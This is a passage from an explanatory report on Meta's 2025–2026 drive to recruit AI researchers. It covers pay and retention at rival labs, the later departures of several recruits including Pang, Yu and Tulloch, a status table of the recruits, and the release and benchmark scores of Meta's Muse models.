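The case for matching Meta's offers rests on what a lab loses when someone leaves. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that employers base these salaries on how much losing the person to a competitor would hurt them. Training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million, so a researcher who finds a more efficient method can save tens of millions on computing alone. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called Meta's offers quite cheap compared with the value the companies create.

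Departing researchers also take knowledge with them. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on Chinese labs, describes what researchers call a model's "recipe": its size, the mixture of training data, and the techniques that worked. The people who developed it also remember which experiments failed. A competitor who hires them can avoid repeating those experiments, so their old employer loses some of its lead.

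Matching one researcher's outside offer usually puts pressure on a lab to raise other researchers' pay too. Suppose a lab raises one researcher's pay by $20 million a year, and 50 colleagues are about as good. Giving them all the same raise would cost over $1 billion a year. If the lab pays only the person with the outside offer, the other 50 learn that they can get a raise by talking to Meta. Chen and Amodei both saw this problem. Their companies acted more alike than their public statements suggest, since both paid a lot and neither promised to match whatever Meta offered.

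Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that 80% of the employees Anthropic had hired over the previous two years were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI engineers were also eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. These figures mostly describe the period before Meta's campaign, so they can help explain why Meta found it easier to recruit from OpenAI than from Anthropic, but they can't show which lab's response worked.

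According to newer figures from the data provider People in AI, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over about a year, so its spending did not leave it with more of them than before. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the same period. The Meta figures cover far more people than the star recruits, and some of the 785 may not have left by choice.

The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. 宁 presents this as a sign that high pay and high turnover go together, but Anthropic's growth would put the median under one year even if nobody had left. A staff that grows by 150% in a year goes from 100 people to 250, so at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year.

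The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that about 50 of its researchers and engineers moved to Anthropic or Meta in the year to August 2026. That is a small share of the roughly 3,000 people OpenAI employed at the start of that year. It is impossible to know how many more would have left without the August award.

So the lab that most firmly refused to match did best. Amodei credited the mission for this again in March 2026, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention After Startup Hits $19 Billion*. Another explanation is the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Burleigh put it at $61.5 billion in August 2025, and by November 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at up to $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. An employee who had $5 million in Anthropic shares at the lower valuation could have about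 $122 million at the higher one, before allowing for dilution from new shares, and so may have lost nothing by turning down $100 million from Meta.

Nobody could be sure of that in the summer of 2025, and some people surely did stay for the mission. But a company can keep refusing to match offers much more easily when the shares its employees already own are rising this fast. Apple didn't match Meta's offers either, but its shares had no such growth ahead of them, and other senior members of Pang's team followed him to Meta within weeks.

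### Did the recruits go for the money?

Zuckerberg answered the "mercenaries" charge by saying that researchers wanted other things more than money. He told The Information in July 2025 that recruits were asking to manage as few people as possible and to have as many chips as possible. Researchers elsewhere describe similar priorities. Axios lists access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to choose a technical approach among the reasons people move.

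Zuckerberg's answer is believable. Some people reportedly refused hundreds of millions from Meta, so money was not enough by itself. But his answer doesn't show that the people who accepted would have come for ordinary pay. Meta was offering both chips and money, and a researcher can want both. Deitke, for one, accepted only after Meta had reportedly doubled its offer.

### Pay in 2026

The best figures on current pay come from Anthropic, which has to publish its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $1.7 billion on its employees, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is an average of almost $1.3 million a year across all employees, not just researchers.

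杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that about two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs, $1.1 billion, was the accounting cost of shares. The rest works out at roughly $450,000 per person per year, including benefits and payroll taxes. Staff costs were about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than twice its revenue in 2023.

Figures for the other labs are rougher. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025, or $2 million for each of about 3,000 employees. The true average was probably lower because the company was growing, and 钟 puts it at about $1.5 million. 钟 also says senior researchers at Google DeepMind make $500,000 to $2 million a year, but warns that some of the pay figures circulating are inflated.

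The rise in pay has not reached everyone in technology. In December 2025 Peter Walker of Carta, which manages share ownership for startups, wrote that pay for AI and machine learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in 12 months. But the average package for a new startup employee, measured in shares, was half what it had been in 2022, according to Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*.

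Meta clearly caused some of the increase in pay. The link is strongest for OpenAI's August 2025 award, because Chen had promised to revise pay in response to Meta's hiring and Altman then cited the market. It is much weaker for Anthropic, which didn't respond to Meta's offers and pays mostly in shares. Revenue growth and the coming share sale can explain much of Anthropic's increase. Axios also reports that some researchers are trying to earn as much as they can now, before AI systems automate more of their work.

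Pay has also jumped in China, where Meta was not the main bidder. An ordinary AI researcher there now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (a little under $300,000), twice as much as a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻. Doctoral interns at the largest companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with about 10,000 a month two years ago. The report attributes the increases to local competition, as Tencent began to compete with ByteDance for researchers and startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot raised large sums to hire with.

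## Who left, who stayed and what the team released

### Early exits in 2025

Ethan Knight, the first recruit to leave, resigned from TBD Lab in August 2025 after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. A Meta spokesperson confirmed this to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*.

News stories often mention Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal along with Knight, but Meta said that neither ever onboarded with TBD Lab. Agarwal did work elsewhere at Meta. He had come from Google DeepMind in April 2025, before MSL existed, and he wrote on X that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Wired reported that Verma, like Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Meta's statement covers only TBD Lab, so it is unclear whether Verma started work in another part of the company.

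Zhao's reported threat to return to OpenAI that summer could have cost Meta far more than any of these exits.

### The reorganization, the job cuts and LeCun

In August 2025 Meta split MSL into its four groups and froze hiring for its AI division indefinitely, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions. For the new recruits, the split mainly meant that they would work in TBD Lab. The freeze didn't affect people who had already joined, and it must have either ended by October or had exceptions, because Tulloch arrived that month.

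Zuckerberg described TBD Lab that September as "a group science project" with very little hierarchy and no deadlines from him. He also said that on such a small team, one person who isn't contributing enough does a lot of damage. Quiroz-Gutierrez raises a possible problem with this approach. A 2011 study of Wall Street research teams found that, past a certain point, adding more stars made a team's results slightly worse, though stock analysts may not be a good guide to AI researchers.

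On 22 October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs at MSL, roughly a fifth of the division. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, so the star recruits kept their jobs. Many of the people laid off had worked at Meta longer than those recruits.

The older part of the division also lost LeCun, who confirmed on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of 2025 after twelve years, five as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. He planned to continue his research on "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at a new startup, with Meta as a partner, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He was an awkward fit for a division built around language models because he had doubts about them.

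### Three major departures in 2026

Ruoming Pang moved to OpenAI in February 2026, about seven months after he joined Meta, so he probably gave up most of his reported package. It is unclear whether any of the Apple colleagues who followed him to Meta have also left.

Jiahui Yu left in August 2026 to found a company, 13 or 14 months after he signed with Meta.

Andrew Tulloch left in September 2026 after about eleven months. Albergotti (2026) first reported the departure in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, published on the news site Semafor on 9 September, the day after Meta launched its Muse agent. His source said Tulloch had delayed leaving until the launch. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by 杨 (2026) in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, reported that Tulloch told colleagues that day he was leaving but did not say where he was going.

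A day later the Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the situation. The Journal is an established source and the report is probably right, but neither company had confirmed the move by then, and Tulloch's website still listed him at TBD Lab, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*. He gave no reason for leaving, and neither he nor Meta responded to Calcalist's requests for comment for *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*. If he did wait for the launch, he probably didn't leave because of a sudden quarrel.

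Other labs were losing senior people at the same time. The Next Web noted that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with three other senior researchers to start a company.

### Gross, Friedman and everyone else

Daniel Gross stayed at Meta but moved from Wang's division, MSL, to Meta Compute. Zuckerberg announced this organization in January 2026 to plan and build the company's AI computing capacity. According to Fortune (2026), Gross leads its long-term planning, which covers how much computing power Meta will need years from now, where to build it, and how to secure scarce chips and energy. He runs Meta Compute with Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of global infrastructure, and both report directly to Zuckerberg, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*.

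The evidence on Nat Friedman is weaker. An undated YesPress profile lists him as MSL's vice president of product and applied research. It mentions the release of Muse Spark, so it dates from April 2026 or later.

The table gives the latest evidence for each person, with the leaders first, then the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo, then everyone else. "Not confirmed" means the latest evidence we found for that person is from mid-2025, around when they joined. It does not mean they have left.

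| Name | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer | November 2026 |
| Nat Friedman | Probably still at MSL | April 2026 or later (undated profile) |
| Daniel Gross | At Meta Compute, outside MSL | January 2026 |
| Trapit Bansal | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Shuchao Bi | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Huiwen Chang | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Ji Lin | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
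| Hongyu Ren | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Jiahui Yu | Left to found a company | August 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | Not confirmed | July 2025 (named chief scientist) |
| Jack Rae | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Pei Sun | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Joel Pobar | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Lucas Beyer | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
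| Xiaohua Zhai | Not confirmed | June 2025 |
| Jason Wei | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Hyung Won Chung | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Yuanzhi Li | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Anton Bakhtin | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Ruoming Pang | Left for OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Mark Lee | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Tom Gunter | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Bowen Zhang | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
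| Matt Deitke | Not confirmed | July 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Left, reportedly for Anthropic | September 2026 |
| Ethan Knight | Left for OpenAI | September 2025 |
| Avi Verma | Reportedly back at OpenAI; never in TBD Lab, according to Meta | September 2025 |
| Rishabh Agarwal | Left Meta; never in TBD Lab, according to Meta | September 2025 |
| Rob Fergus | Not confirmed | Mid-2025 (running FAIR) |
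| Yann LeCun | Left to found a startup | November 2025 |
| Dawn Song | Vice president of AI research | June 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Joined MSL | August 2026 |

### How many of the memo's eleven stayed?

Yu is the only one of the memo's eleven researchers known to have left. That gives a retention rate, about 17 months after the memo, of at most

10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91%.

The true rate could be lower, because the other ten are all "not confirmed". Each unnoticed departure would lower it by 9 percentage points, so two would bring it down to 73%. Reporters follow these people closely and reported Tulloch's exit the same day, so it is unlikely that many have left unnoticed. But Tulloch was famous for his pay offer, and a less well-known researcher could leave with much less attention.

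Three of the 22 researchers whose backgrounds are given in the earlier table of recruits (Pang, Yu and Tulloch) have left, so retention is at most 86%. Adding Knight lowers that maximum to 83%, or 19 out of 23. As Knight's case suggests, people who leave within a month are less likely to be on any such list, which makes retention look better than it was.

Even a retention rate of 83% would be good for Meta, compared with the 64% that Burleigh reported for its earlier hires. But the recruits' unvested shares gave them an unusually strong reason to stay, so high retention is weak evidence that they were happy there.

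The website alphaXiv, where researchers discuss papers, counted a much larger number of departures from Meta, more than 200. That count covers the whole company, including people who had worked there for years before the 2025 campaign. It can't be used to calculate a retention rate for the star recruits because it doesn't show how many of them joined or how many left. Even if all of TBD Lab's roughly 50 members had left, they would make up at most about a quarter of alphaXiv's total.

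### Meta kept hiring

Meta replaced some of the people who left with others of similar standing. It hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's article on Tulloch. The Gross who came from that startup and now leads engineering teams at MSL, as The Next Web (2026) reported in April, is not Daniel Gross.

That month Meta also recruited three people from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project: Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) describes their work as planning and building computing capacity, so they fit Meta Compute better than TBD Lab. In June, Dawn Song became vice president of AI research. Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026) reports that Song wants AI agents to be "economically valuable" and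 says the goal is not to replace humans.

Luke Metz joined MSL in late August and reports to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 to help start Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI early in 2026, so this was his third move in about two years. He arrived the same month Yu left and shortly before Tulloch resigned. Exits at this level may reflect how often researchers change jobs as much as they reflect on Meta.

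Meta also kept buying startups. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that Meta bought Conductor for MSL in November 2026. Conductor makes an app for running several AI coding agents at once.

### The Muse models

Meta committed most of its money before it had seen what the new team could build. Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that at the end of 2025 the company was excited about the lab's progress but "we haven't seen the models yet". By his offhand estimate, Meta was about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on computing, and he asked Wang if he was sure it would work.

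MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Muse Spark powers Meta's AI assistant. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked it among the top five models at the time. By early August the lab had also released Muse Image and Muse Video. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and is small enough to run on a personal computer. With Glimmer, Meta returned to the kind of freely available model that had made Llama popular.

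The Muse agent followed on 8 September. With a user's permission it can send emails, shop online and do other tasks. It soon became the most popular free app on Apple's American App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to data Witman cites from the research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads don't measure how many people kept using the app, and Meta can promote a new app to the billions of people who use its other products.

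On 12 October MSL released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. According to Witman, Muse Wonder was the first MSL model that Meta called "frontier-class", meaning among the most capable in the world. Meta reported state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. By 9 November it had added Muse Ember, a cheap model for simpler work.

Meta did less well in independent testing. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The leading model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Muse Ember scored 36 but cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, so Meta looks more competitive on price than on capability.

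The score of 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder, which is weaker than Muse Wonder Full. VentureBeat reported that developers could use only the standard version through Meta's API, the interface that lets outside software run a model. That is probably why Artificial Analysis scored that version. The gap between Meta's best model and Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore probably smaller than 21 points, though how much smaller is unknown.
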